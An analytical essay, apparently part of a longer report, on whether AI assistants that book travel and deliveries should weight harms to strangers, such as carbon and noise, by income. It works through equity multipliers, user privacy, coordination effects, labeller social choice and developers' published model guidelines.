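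Jonathan Adler, an American law professor, uses this idea against people who believe in strong property rights. *Taking Property Rights Seriously* (2009) notes that many advocates of free-market environmental policy oppose emission cuts because the cuts might cost more than the damage they prevent. Adler replies that a warmer and richer world might well have higher total welfare, but that this wouldn't entitle industrialised countries to infringe the rights of people in poorer ones. For someone who takes rights seriously, benefits to other people don't cancel what is owed to those whose rights are infringed.

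The view requires agreement about who has harmed whom. Risse's *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* disputes Pogge's claim that the global economic order harms poor people, and credits that order with much of the improvement in human well-being over the past 200 years. The physical link between carbon dioxide emissions and damage is much clearer than the effects of an entire economic order, so repair is a more plausible basis for a carbon penalty than for a general duty to reduce world poverty.

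It also requires poor people to compensate rich victims in full, which many of its supporters may not expect. If a user with an income of $25,000 does $2 of harm to the banker, an income weight reduces the harm to 50 cents in the user's dollars, but the user still owes $2. Sub-Saharan Africa's cost of compensation in FUND is high for the same reason. Many people would excuse a poor emitter from paying a rich victim, but that makes the debt depend on income again.

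Agarwala and Tol applied the idea to whole countries. They define a country's net liability as the harm its current emissions do to others minus the harm that others' emissions do to it. This can be written as

net liability = worldwide damage × (share of emissions − share of damage)

so a country that produces 10% of emissions and suffers 12% of the damage should receive 2% of the total. China has the largest net liability, at $8.1 billion a year, followed by Russia at $2.0 billion. India would pay about $260 million. Nigeria and Bangladesh would receive money, as one might expect, but so would Japan ($1.7 billion) and the United States (just over $1 billion).

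The amounts are small because Agarwala and Tol use a social cost of carbon of only $7 per tonne of carbon, less than 2% of the EPA's figure. A higher price would multiply every payment without changing who pays whom. Rich countries come out as creditors partly because their emissions are now low relative to the size of their economies, and partly because their property exposed to damage is more valuable. Including emissions back to 1960 leaves the pattern roughly the same, but starting there omits more than a century in which Europe and North America did most of the emitting.

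Equity weights could reverse which country owes compensation. Suppose a rich country emits 40% of the world's carbon dioxide and suffers $60 of damage, while a poor country emits the other 60% and suffers $40. In plain dollars, the rich country bears 60% of the damage but produces only 40% of the emissions, so it should receive the difference, $20. If people in the poor country have a fifth of the income and η is 1, their damage counts as $200. The rich country's share of the damage then falls to 23%, below its share of emissions, so it owes compensation instead.

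Agarwala and Tol think it natural to leave the weights out because countries would pay compensation in money. That is reasonable if someone pays, but an assistant's penalty covers damage that nobody repairs, so the case for weights still holds.

### What an assistant owes its user

An assistant's duty to its user is a special duty, and Goodin explains special duties as a way of dividing up the duties that everybody has towards everybody else. On a crowded beach, everyone has some duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but a hundred rescuers would get in each other's way, so the job goes to a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with their own doctor than with a small share of every doctor's time, and defendants do better with their own lawyer.

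An assistant that knows one user's plans and budget can serve that person better than one that tries to serve the whole world. This justifies some favouritism in Singer's sense, since an impartial observer could approve of it. But Goodin adds that the arrangement is fair only if everybody has an advocate, and that it would be wrong to press one party's claims strongly against people who have none. The victims of diffuse harm usually have no advocate when the decision is made. For example, the poor neighbour may have an assistant too, but nobody consults it when the user books a flight.

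The argument also gives no reason for an assistant to favour the user's compatriots, because nobody has assigned the assistant to them. Suppose that assistants in Detroit and in Windsor, just across the Canadian border, give harm to foreigners half weight. An action in Detroit brings the user there $5 and costs someone in Windsor $8, and an action in Windsor brings the user there $5 and costs someone in Detroit $8. Each assistant counts the harm as $4 and goes ahead, so each city loses $3 overall. Favouring users over strangers can cause the same kind of loss, but it gives people a dedicated helper, which favouring compatriots does not.

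Some users will still care more about their own town, and an assistant could respect this by giving local harm extra weight when the user pays to avoid it. A user who pays $3 more for a quieter delivery van takes nothing from anyone abroad. But if the only way to avoid noise at home is to move the same noise to a town across the border, giving one town more weight has the same effect as giving the other less, and the other town's residents bear the burden instead of the user.

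## Putting the weights into an assistant's penalty

A designer who accepts income weights still has to turn them into something an assistant can calculate just before it makes a booking. Suppose a user wants to reach a distant city and can either fly or take the train. The calculation has five steps:

1. Name the kinds of harm. The flight adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and noise around the airport.
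2. Estimate the size of each. If the flight emits half a tonne more than the train and a tonne does $190 of unweighted damage, the extra carbon does $95 of harm.
3. Find the incidence, which means working out who bears each harm and how much those people earn.
4. Apply the weights. Say they raise the price of carbon to $600 a tonne, so the $95 becomes $300.
5. Compare the result with the user's benefit, which is the most the user would pay to fly instead of taking the train, after allowing for the difference in fares. Say this is $150.

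The example is illustrative and uses a reference income of $50,000 and η = 1 throughout. The $190 is the EPA's estimate, but the $600 is a round number. It is somewhat lower than the $760 you get by multiplying $190 by the factor of roughly 4 that Prest and colleagues found at η = 1.

### One multiplier for each kind of harm

An assistant could not feasibly work out who bears the harm person by person. Yang and colleagues met this problem with their objective that adds a bystander's empowerment to the user's. With several bystanders, the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take, which the researchers consider potentially unrealistic.

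But analysts can calculate an average weight in advance, as Acland did for the people affected by American regulations. For each kind of harm, this gives

multiplier = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

which is the weighted sum divided by the unweighted sum. The assistant then estimates the unweighted harm, looks up the multiplier and adds up the results:

penalty = (carbon multiplier × carbon harm) + (noise multiplier × noise harm) + …

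This gives the same answer as weighting every victim separately, as long as the harm falls on people in the proportions the analysts assumed. That condition is almost exactly true for carbon dioxide, because a tonne from one aircraft mixes into the atmosphere like any other. Here are three made-up cases.

| Harm | Unweighted | Who bears it | Multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a tonne of carbon dioxide | $95 | People worldwide | 3.16 | $300 |
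| Airport noise | $4 | Residents on $25,000 | 2 | $8 |
| Delay on a commuter road | $3 | Drivers on $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000, a third each | 1.02 | $3.05 |

The multiplier for delay is close to one because the weights above and below one nearly cancel. (It would be exactly one if the analysts had priced everyone's time at the same rate, since an equal rate already includes the weight at η = 1.) So a designer with limited time should work on the carbon multiplier first and doesn't need to adjust for congestion among people of average income.

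Economists use a similar average, called the distributional characteristic, to judge taxes and benefit payments. Coady and Skoufias, in *On the Targeting and Redistributive Efficiencies of Alternative Transfer Instruments*, split it into one part for how well a policy is targeted and another for how well it redistributes. The multiplier for a harm can likewise change with which people are affected and how the loss is divided among them.

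A multiplier can also cover too wide an area. In the earlier example of two streets, residents on $25,000 would each pay $1 to avoid the noise and residents on $100,000 would each pay $4. Separate weights of 2 and 0.5 bring the penalty to $2 a resident on both streets. A single multiplier of 0.8 for the whole city would reduce both amounts by the same proportion, to $0.80 and $3.20, so the cars would still go down the poorer street. Separate multipliers for each district would solve this, but the assistant would then be sorting neighbourhoods by income, even though it never judged an individual.

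### Three designs for the same flight

The designer also has to decide whether to weight the user's benefit. The table compares three designs for users who would each pay $150 to fly.

| User's income | No weights | Only the harm weighted | Both sides weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Flight ($150 against $95) | Train ($150 against $300) | Flight ($375 against $300) |
| $50,000 | Flight ($150 against $95) | Train ($150 against $300) | Train ($150 against $300) |
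| $200,000 | Flight ($150 against $95) | Train ($150 against $300) | Train ($37.50 against $300) |

Everyone flies if nothing is weighted, and nobody flies if only the harm is weighted. With both sides weighted, users with incomes below $25,000 fly and those above it take the train. The poorer user's result is close. At $760 a tonne, the harm would be $380 and that user would take the train too.

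If the assistant weights harms to other people, it should also weight the user's benefit, even though the penalty is about other people. The weights rest on the claim that a dollar is worth more to someone who has less, and this is as true of users as of anyone else. An assistant that weighted only the harm would count a $10 loss to the user on $20,000 as $25 if it were working for a stranger, but as $10 if it were working for that user. Nothing in the welfare argument justifies the difference. Weighting only the harm also fails by its own standard, because it takes a benefit worth $375 from a poor user to spare other people $300.

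As in the earlier flight table, this design also lets the choice of reference income change the recommendation.

Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, examined a proposal to lower the American limit for fine particles in outdoor air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. The net benefits were higher when they weighted only the benefits than when they also weighted the costs, because poor households would pay part of the cost. An assistant that weights only the harm makes a similar mistake, and is too strict with users below the reference income and too lenient with users above it.

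### A price that rises with the user's income

Weighting both sides has the same effect as charging each user a different price for carbon, in that user's own dollars. The price is $240 a tonne for the user on $20,000, $600 for the user on $50,000 and $2,400 for the user on $200,000. If the flight emits half a tonne, the assistant would recommend it to the richest user only if that user valued it at more than $1,200.

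That is unequal treatment by income, and many users would resent it. But it doesn't mean that a rich person's enjoyment counts for less. Suppose the users on $20,000 and $200,000 would enjoy the flight equally and would pay for it in proportion to their incomes, $150 for the poorer user and $1,500 for the richer one. After weighting, both benefits come to $375, and both users fly. The richer user in the table takes the train because someone on $200,000 who would pay only $150 to fly doesn't care much about flying.

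If the assistant also counts its user's well-being twice as much as anyone else's, the dividing line moves from $25,000 to $50,000. The user on $200,000 would fly only if the assistant counted their well-being more than eight times as much.

Some theoretical work on taxes supports income-based charges for harm, but only under certain conditions. Fleurbaey and Kornek's *When redistribution makes personalized pricing of externalities useless* (2021) extends the case for redistributing through taxes to pollution charges. Under assumptions similar to Hylland and Zeckhauser's, a single price combined with the right income tax does at least as well as charges that vary with income.

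If the income tax can't change, however, charges that favour people who gain more from an extra dollar can raise total welfare, even if the existing tax already redistributes too much. This case applies to an assistant's designer, who can't change the tax. Kornek and colleagues apply similar reasoning to carbon prices. Without transfers between countries, the best price can differ from one country to another.

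Richer people shouldn't necessarily pay more per tonne. In *Pigouvian Income Taxation*, Ahlvik, Liski and Mäkimattila (2024) model a government that doesn't know how much pollution hurts each person, how costly it would be for each to pollute less, or what each could earn. The best charge for pollution can then either rise or fall with income. For new cars in Finland, where people with lower incomes were more likely to buy polluting models, they found that a charge rising with income would increase welfare. They found the opposite for household electricity.

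These findings concern taxes, which raise revenue and affect how much people work. An assistant's penalty raises no revenue, so a rich user who takes the train because of it gives up a benefit without paying anyone. The research shows that income-dependent charges can make sense, but an assistant's designer can't copy the tax schedules. Governments already have some income-dependent policies. Ahlvik and colleagues list Californian plans for income-based electricity charges, an American tax credit for clean vehicles that excluded couples with incomes above $300,000, and a French subsidy for electric cars that is larger for low-income buyers.

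### What the assistant would have to know about its user

To weight the user's side, an assistant needs to know roughly what the user earns. An assistant with access to the user's email, calendar and payments could probably guess without asking, but people who let an assistant book their travel haven't necessarily agreed to let it estimate their salary. Other people can lose privacy too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an "externality of inference", in which what a system learns about one person changes another person's position. For example, an estimate of a user's household income reveals a good deal about the user's spouse.

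A wrong guess about income can also hurt the user. If the assistant assumes that the user who earns $20,000 earns $40,000, it values the flight at $187.50 instead of $375 and recommends the train.

However, the assistant rarely needs an exact figure. At η = 1, each choice has a dividing line at

income = reference income × user's benefit / weighted harm

The income threshold is $25,000 for the flight, and it would be $100,000 for a flight worth $600 to the user. Any income estimate on the correct side of the threshold gives the correct recommendation. A designer could therefore let users choose one of four or five income bands and store the answer on their own device. Users would have a reason to pick too low a band, since this makes the penalty smaller. But they could also ignore the recommendation, so a false answer gives them little extra power unless the assistant books without asking.

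A cruder solution is to use the average income of the user's country. This requires no personal information and captures the largest income differences, which are between countries. But in a country with an average income of $50,000, the assistant would send the user who earns $20,000 by train, as it would if it weighted only the harm. Poor users in rich countries lose most from protecting privacy this way. Asking users for their income band seems better, with the national average as a fallback for those who don't want to answer.

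### Who really bears the harm

An assistant often has worse information about victims than about users. The German handbook by Eser and colleagues puts the health damage from a tonne of fine particles at €66,900 if it comes from a power station with a tall chimney and €245,900 if it comes from a low industrial chimney in a large city. That nearly fourfold difference reflects how many people breathe the particles, before any adjustment for their incomes. The handbook gives no general value for losses of biodiversity or for most water pollution, because Eser and colleagues consider the data and methods inadequate.

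Average incomes also hide poor people in rich places, as in the earlier example of a district with two residents. Suppose a city has an average income of $60,000. A tenth of its residents earn $15,000, live beside the main roads and suffer half the traffic noise. The rest earn $65,000. A multiplier based on average income would be 0.83, which would reduce the penalty for noise, but the correct multiplier is 2.05, which would roughly double it.

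The same thing can happen with carbon. In simulations by Kornek and colleagues, inequality within countries made the social cost of carbon for some regions up to four times what it would have been if everyone in a country were equal, when every household in a region lost the same amount of money and nobody compensated the poorer ones. When governments redistributed income optimally by their own standards, the increase was at most about 40%. An accurate carbon multiplier would therefore depend on how well dozens of governments look after their poorest citizens over the coming century. Nobody knows that, so a multiplier of 3.16 is more precise than the evidence allows.

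More detailed data can make matters worse. Using data on individual households, Hahn and Muller found that 66% of the weighted net benefits of the stricter air-quality limit went to the poorest 0.01% of households. They call this the "dictator paradox", because a few people with almost no income can decide the result. In some of their calculations, grouping households differently turned net benefits into net costs or the reverse.

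A single very low reported income could distort a multiplier. Suppose 10,000 people each suffer $1 of harm, and all of them earn $50,000 except one, who reports an income of $5. That person's weight is 10,000, which raises the multiplier from 1 to about 2. Somebody who reports $5 may be living on savings or may own a business that had a bad year, so the doubled penalty may not reflect any poverty.

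The US Federal Emergency Management Agency deals with this by treating households below the 5th percentile of income as if they were at the 5th percentile. If the designer treated everyone earning below $15,000 as earning $15,000, the multiplier in the example would fall to almost exactly 1. But like Acland's cap on the weights, this floor suits only local harms in a rich country. Estimating what people consume, instead of using the income they report, would work better for both local harms and carbon.

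### Income that poor workers lose

So far the calculation has counted harms to other people but not benefits. A user who chooses a distant holiday emits more carbon, but also gives work to cooks, cleaners and guides, some of whom are very poor. Buying imported clothes or ordering a delivery can have similar effects. An assistant that steers users away from these purchases reduces the harm but also takes income away from the workers.

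Suppose a distant holiday emits one tonne more than a nearby one. The distant holiday would earn local workers on $5,000 a year $60 more than they would otherwise have earned, and the nearby holiday would do the same for workers on $25,000.

| Workers' income | Carbon | Distant workers' gain | Nearby workers' loss | Net penalty on the distant holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $600 | – | – | $600 |
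| Counted in plain dollars | $600 | −$60 | +$60 | $600 |
| Weighted | $600 | −$600 | +$120 | $120 |

Analysts who add up plain dollars can often ignore this kind of effect, because one group of workers gains what another loses. With income weights, the gain and the loss no longer cancel, so the designer has to count both. If the assistant weights the carbon damage but ignores the wages, it will systematically steer money away from poor countries, even though the weights are meant to protect poor people.

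The $60 is the least certain number in the example. Foreign owners may keep most of what a tourist spends, and a worker who loses one job may find another. If the distant workers gained only $10, their weighted gain would be $100 and the net penalty would be $620. An assistant couldn't reasonably work out the workers' gain for each hotel, but analysts could estimate an average for each country and industry, as they would for a harm.

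Couriers are a simpler case because they work nearby. If a delivery causes $1 of congestion among people of average income and brings an extra $2 to a courier who earns $25,000, the weighted benefit is $4. An assistant that advised against the delivery because of the traffic would do more harm than good, even before counting the convenience to the user.

Some people will object that buying nothing harms nobody, because the user doesn't owe anyone a purchase. That is a reasonable view about rights, but someone who holds it can't also justify the weights by adding up everyone's well-being, because a lost wage reduces well-being just as a flooded kitchen does. Hahn and Muller make a related point when they suggest that supporters of environmental justice look at the costs each group bears as well as the quality of its environment.

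### Millions of assistants at once

One user's choice not to fly changes emissions very little, because an aircraft with one more empty seat burns almost the same fuel. The half tonne in the example is an average, and emissions fall by that much per person only when airlines cut flights because many people have stopped booking. Millions of assistants using the same penalty can cause those cuts, and they also change prices.

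Suppose that for every ten users who take the train, air fares fall enough to attract four other passengers. Each user who switches then saves 0.3 tonnes instead of 0.5, and the weighted harm avoided is $180 instead of $300. For a user on $30,000, the flight's $150 advantage counts as $250. That user should take the train under the simple calculation, but should fly once the assistant accounts for the change in fares. A designer should base the penalty on the change in emissions that remains after fares adjust, though this is much harder to estimate than the fuel an aircraft burns.

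Traffic raises a different difficulty, because each extra car does more harm than the one before. For example, 1,000 cars might have to choose between two streets, one where residents have incomes of $25,000 and one where they have incomes of $100,000. On either street, one more car does a cent of unweighted harm for every car already there. The weights are 2 for the poorer street and 0.5 for the richer one, so the total weighted harm is lowest, at $2,000, when 200 cars take the poorer street and 800 take the richer one. If every assistant picks the street with the lower weight, all 1,000 cars take the richer one and the weighted harm is $2,500. If the assistants instead react to the latest traffic report, they may all switch back and forth together. They need some way to split up, such as each choosing the poorer street with a probability of 20%.

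Even without such failures of coordination, Großmann warns, AI can make ordinary actions cheap enough to overwhelm institutions built for human-scale demand.

An agent's mistakes also do more harm when it repeats them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes "propagation" in its formula for the expected harm from an agent's errors, because an agent may repeat a faulty order forty times before anyone checks. An assistant with a wrong multiplier would likewise repeat the error across bookings, and nobody would notice it in any single one.

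The lost income of poor workers also becomes more serious. Losing one guest barely affects a resort, but if thousands of assistants stop recommending the same destination, a cleaner there may lose half a year's income. At η = 1, that loss does 39% more damage to the cleaner's well-being than a multiplier calculated for small losses would imply.

### Weights that training has already set

Leaving out the penalty wouldn't make an assistant neutral between people. Developers usually train a language model by asking people, called labellers, which of two answers they prefer, then adjusting the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in social choice, the study of how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

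They prove that pooling everyone's labels anonymously has the same expected effect on each person as a lottery in which the developer picks a labeller at random for each question and follows that person's choice. So people who supply more labels have more weight. If 90 labellers want an assistant to recommend the flight, 10 want it to recommend the train, and all supply the same number of labels, the model will recommend the flight about 90% of the time. A farmer in Niger who has never labelled anything has weight only to the extent that the labellers care about farmers in Niger.

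The lottery also takes little account of how much is at stake. Suppose a shortcut saves each of 90 people $1 and costs each of 10 residents $50. The residents lose $500 in total and the others gain only $90, but if people consistently choose what is best for themselves, the model will still recommend the shortcut 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare such a lottery can lose. In the recorded choices they examined, however, which covered kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited.

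The proofs assume that each person's preferences are a fixed weighted sum of certain features of the options, and that the questions in training resemble the ones people ask later. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the lottery is an approximation. It still shows that developers set weights when they decide whom to hire as labellers, even if they never think about weights.

In theory, a developer could put equity weights into the training instead of using an explicit penalty. If developers can adjust the weight of each person's labels on each question, they can make the model follow any weighted average of the labellers' preferences. This is impossible with anonymous labels, which allow at most one result for a given group of labellers. So the developer would have to record who gave each label and what that person earns, which brings back the privacy problem. The result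 would also reflect what poorer labellers prefer, which isn't the same as how much harm an action does to poor people. An explicit multiplier is easier to check and correct.

Some designers may prefer to set a floor on how badly anyone can fare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a system that maximises total welfare subject to such a floor makes the same choices as one that has no floor but gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Without a floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from accommodating a few people.

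The extra weight from a floor depends on how badly someone would fare under the system, while an equity weight depends on income. With traffic noise, a floor would protect a rich street if every car were about to go down it, but an income weight would make that street the first choice for traffic.

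## Distributional judgments made by a commercial product

In the previous section's example, flying was worth $150 more than taking the train to a user with an income of $50,000. Income weights raised the flight's harm from $95 to $300, so an assistant that used them would choose the train even though the user wanted to fly. The user may well ask why a software company gets to make that decision.

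### Consent and mandate

One complaint is that the user pays for a service and never agreed to give anything up for poorer people. This applies more to the weights than to the penalty itself. Someone might accept a $95 charge for the damage they cause but object to the other $205, which comes from a judgment about what a dollar is worth to different people.

Users' instructions leave a lot unsaid. Kolt imagines a user telling an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the agent may use any platform that makes a profit or must respect unstated limits. A request to book a trip leaves similar gaps. The user hasn't said whether the assistant should consider strangers, and the strangers haven't agreed to anything.

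The lack of consent is a much better argument against a hidden penalty than against a disclosed one. A human travel agent who secretly kept the best flights from richer clients would betray them, but one who told every client about the policy would just lose some business. A hidden penalty would be a clear case of information asymmetry, where an agent knows things that the person it works for doesn't. Kolt counts this among the basic problems with AI agents.

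Voters can also remove a government whose distributional weights they dislike, but they don't elect the company that makes an AI assistant. OpenAI makes a similar argument about its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models shouldn't pursue that goal on their own. If they chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

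Private businesses often make moral choices without a democratic mandate, as when a restaurant decides not to serve meat. But the restaurant's customers can eat elsewhere, while a few companies supply the AI assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. If one of those assistants gave more weight to harms to some people than to others, the effect would be a little like a regulation, so the lack of a mandate matters more as a company's market share grows.

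Companies can consult the public, as OpenAI did in pilot studies with about 1,000 people, reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Such studies can show a company what its users would find offensive, but 1,000 participants can't authorise a price for flood damage in Bangladesh. National elections can't fully authorise one either, because the Bangladeshis who suffer the damage don't vote in Germany or the United States. If a carbon price needs the consent of everyone it affects, a price of zero doesn't meet that requirement either.

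### Disagreement about η

Informed people disagree about η, and a company that chooses a value for it imposes that choice on users who would have chosen differently. Better AI won't necessarily resolve this disagreement. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between moral values.

The disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. If a typical American could take the same flight, with the unweighted harm fixed at $95, Prest and colleagues' multipliers of roughly 4 and 10 would give a weighted harm of about $380 at η = 1 and $950 at η = 1.5.

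| Value of flying to the user | No weights ($95) | η = 1 ($380) | η = 1.5 ($950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | Train | Train | Train |
| $150 | Flight | Train | Train |
| $600 | Flight | Flight | Train |
| $1,000 | Flight | Flight | Flight |

People who accept weights but argue over whether η is 1 or 1.5 disagree only about the $600 flight. The $150 flight is disputed only between people who accept weights and people who don't. An assistant could use the disputed range of η to decide when to consult its user. It could also use a value near the low end of that range, so that most people who accept weights would think the charge reasonable or too small.

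### Weights that suit the company

A company that sets the weights also decides which harms to count. The data centres that run its assistant use electricity and can be noisy. Suppose one disturbs 10,000 people who have incomes of $25,000 a year and would each pay $20 a year for quiet. The harm is $200,000 a year without weights and $400,000 at η = 1 with a reference income of $50,000. If the company weighted harms from its users' flights but not from its own buildings, it would be asking users to follow a rule it ignored itself.

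A company that earns commissions on hotel bookings but not on train tickets also has a reason to be convinced by a low estimate of aviation damage. And it could give a high weight to a harm that its users rarely cause, which would look generous and cost it almost nothing.

Developers have made promises that address part of this problem. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. But it also asks Claude to weigh the reputational, legal and political harm an action could do to Anthropic. The risk of a public row over equity weights could therefore count against using them, however good the case for them was.

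These promises concern how a model treats its users, so they wouldn't stop a company from choosing a convenient η before training. It would help more if the company had to apply the same weights to its own operations and let outsiders check them. Anthoff and Tol ask governments for the same consistency.

### Rivals without a penalty

An assistant that sometimes sends people by train will lose some users to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on similar pressure in giving companies that build on OpenAI's models broad freedom to restrict what users can do, on the assumption that those that restrict too much will be less competitive.

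When users can switch to a rival, a strong penalty can do less good than a weak one. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, suppose the full weighted penalty would change 30 bookings, but 25 of the people affected switch to a rival and fly anyway. The penalty then changes only five bookings. If a smaller penalty would change 12 bookings and drive away only two of those users, it changes ten. A company acting alone might therefore do the most good with a penalty below the true harm, depending on how many users would leave.

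There seems to be little direct evidence about whether people would accept an assistant that weighs harms to others against their own convenience. The closest evidence is about self-driving cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Losing $150 worth of convenience is much less serious than dying, so people might be more willing to accept an assistant that penalizes options for their carbon emissions. But as with the cars, they may well prefer that other people use it.

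Users may also accept a small sacrifice if it saves them money, as when Google Maps offers a slightly slower route that uses less fuel. A law could remove the rival's advantage by requiring every assistant to apply the same penalty, but the political agreement needed to pass it is missing.

### The choices that assistants already make

An assistant that picks one flight from a list has to trade price against emissions, even if its designer never thought about it. Removing the penalty wouldn't return these decisions to the user, because giving emissions no weight is still one way to make that trade. Adding up losses without weighting them is, as explained earlier, also a judgment about whose losses matter.

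Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, measured some of these unannounced choices. They gave 30 tasks, such as buying a battery or working out a tip, to six language models and to 100 people in the United States. Each model did every task 100 times, starting afresh each time. The models, from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, were current or slightly out of date in late summer 2024. The instructions didn't mention the values the researchers were studying.

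| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the greenest of four flights, which costs more | 28% | From 0% (Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5) to about 50% (Llama 3 and Claude 3) |
| Buy a $50 fruit basket at a farmers' market instead of a $45 one from a chain | 76% | 100% for Claude 3, at most 5% for the other five |
| Buy a $15 battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data instead of a $12.50 one from a shop that does | 70% | 100% for all six |
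| Add a tip to a restaurant bill (average) | 19.1% | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5) |

On all 30 tasks, at least some models differed from people by more than chance would explain, and on 21 tasks all six did. On 27 tasks, at least some models differed from one another. For the flights, every model differed from every other.

Some of these choices move money between people. On a $60 meal, the average person would tip about $11.50, compared with $5.40 if GPT-3.5 set the tip. The diner would then keep about $6 more, and the waiter may well be the poorer of the two. Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided on this outcome.

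The audit is better evidence that models make such choices than that they hold stable values. When Arunasalam and colleagues changed the order of the options in some of the tasks, all six models' choices changed considerably, although they didn't match people's choices in any order. None of the tasks the paper describes in detail varied the income of a person who would be harmed, so the results don't show that any model applies something like an equity weight. Newer models may behave differently, but they will still have to make choices such as which flight to pick.

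Arunasalam and colleagues want an assistant to reflect each user's own values. If 60% of people would buy the greener product, the assistant should find out which users want it rather than buy it 60% of the time. This approach is good when only the user is affected, but when the harm is spread across many people, it lets the person who benefits decide how much everyone else's losses count.

The human answers also hint at whether people would accept a greener but more expensive flight. Only slightly more than a quarter of participants chose it, even though they were spending imaginary money. The researchers note that people who know they are in a study may also pick whatever seems most ethical, so the share who would pay with their own money might be smaller. Participants also chose for themselves, so the tasks don't show how people would react if an assistant chose the expensive flight for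 them.

### What developers say about harm to others

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version therefore organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

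Two of the Model Spec's five core values, minimising harm and care, could apply to a carbon penalty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The damage from a flight is foreseeable, and poverty is one such circumstance. But neither value specifies how much of a user's money a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost.

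Other parts of OpenAI's guidance favour the user. The 2025 version aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others", a phrase that hardly covers harms too small for any one person to notice. OpenAI's explanation from March 2026 gives the example of a user who requests a business plan for a tobacco company. In that example, a good answer supplies the plan, while a bad one begins by asking the user to address ethical concerns. Lecturing users about carbon emissions every time they search for flights would probably count as a bad answer too.

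Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October version of the spec with its predecessor. The October version makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, whereas the earlier version made it a rule that they couldn't. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. The new version also warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person really wants or what future society should choose. A hidden equity weight would be hard to reconcile with this warning about private decisions, but the warning has less force against a weight that users know about and can turn off.

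When users' wishes conflict with other people's well-being, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it would happen anyway, and how vulnerable those involved are. Anthropic generally considers society-wide harms worse than contained ones. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested, so Claude should take more care when choosing a high-emission flight unprompted than when booking one the user picked.

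These factors don't all favour a larger penalty. The breadth of the harm from carbon dioxide counts against the flight, but the aircraft would probably have left anyway. Anthropic's example of vulnerability concerns people who may be talking to Claude through a consumer product, rather than poor strangers abroad. The company's unranked list of values for Claude to balance includes both equal treatment of all individuals and protection of vulnerable groups. Someone could cite the first against equity weights and the second for them.

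Both companies also want their models to be careful with political influence. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to answer politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. An equity weight would nudge just as many people, though through the model's actions rather than its arguments.

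Neither company appears to have committed to weighting harm by income, and their principles are compatible with an η of 0 or 2. The online introduction to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but adds that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A dedicated booking agent might therefore need its own rules.

### Political exposure

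A company can't rely on governments to agree that equity weights are legitimate. Germany publishes weighted carbon values, while the United States allowed weights for little more than a year and then largely stopped pricing carbon. Some objections to the American figures aren't technical. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Clark, who issued the order to agencies, repeated President Trump's claims that the figures suffered from "politicization" and had no foundation in legislation. A company whose assistant used the EPA's $190 a tonne would be using a number that the president has publicly attacked, even before adding weights.

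The American government has also set conditions for the AI it buys. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying these principles.

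A company could defend an equity weight as an estimate of how much a loss hurts rather than an ideological judgment, but officials who consider the carbon figures political are unlikely to be persuaded. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that wants to sell the same model to the government and to consumers has a reason to keep the weights out of training and put them in a visible setting, which would fit the exception for judgments that the user can see.

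Unequal treatment can anger the public too. After Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by nationality, a blogger repeated the experiment with newer models and found that most of them put white people's lives far below other people's. The blogger called the Claude models "extremely woke" and urged developers to decide which values they want their models to have and publish them. Some readers objected that the answers depended heavily on wording. One model put "undocumented immigrants" at the top of its ranking and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although the two terms describe the same people.

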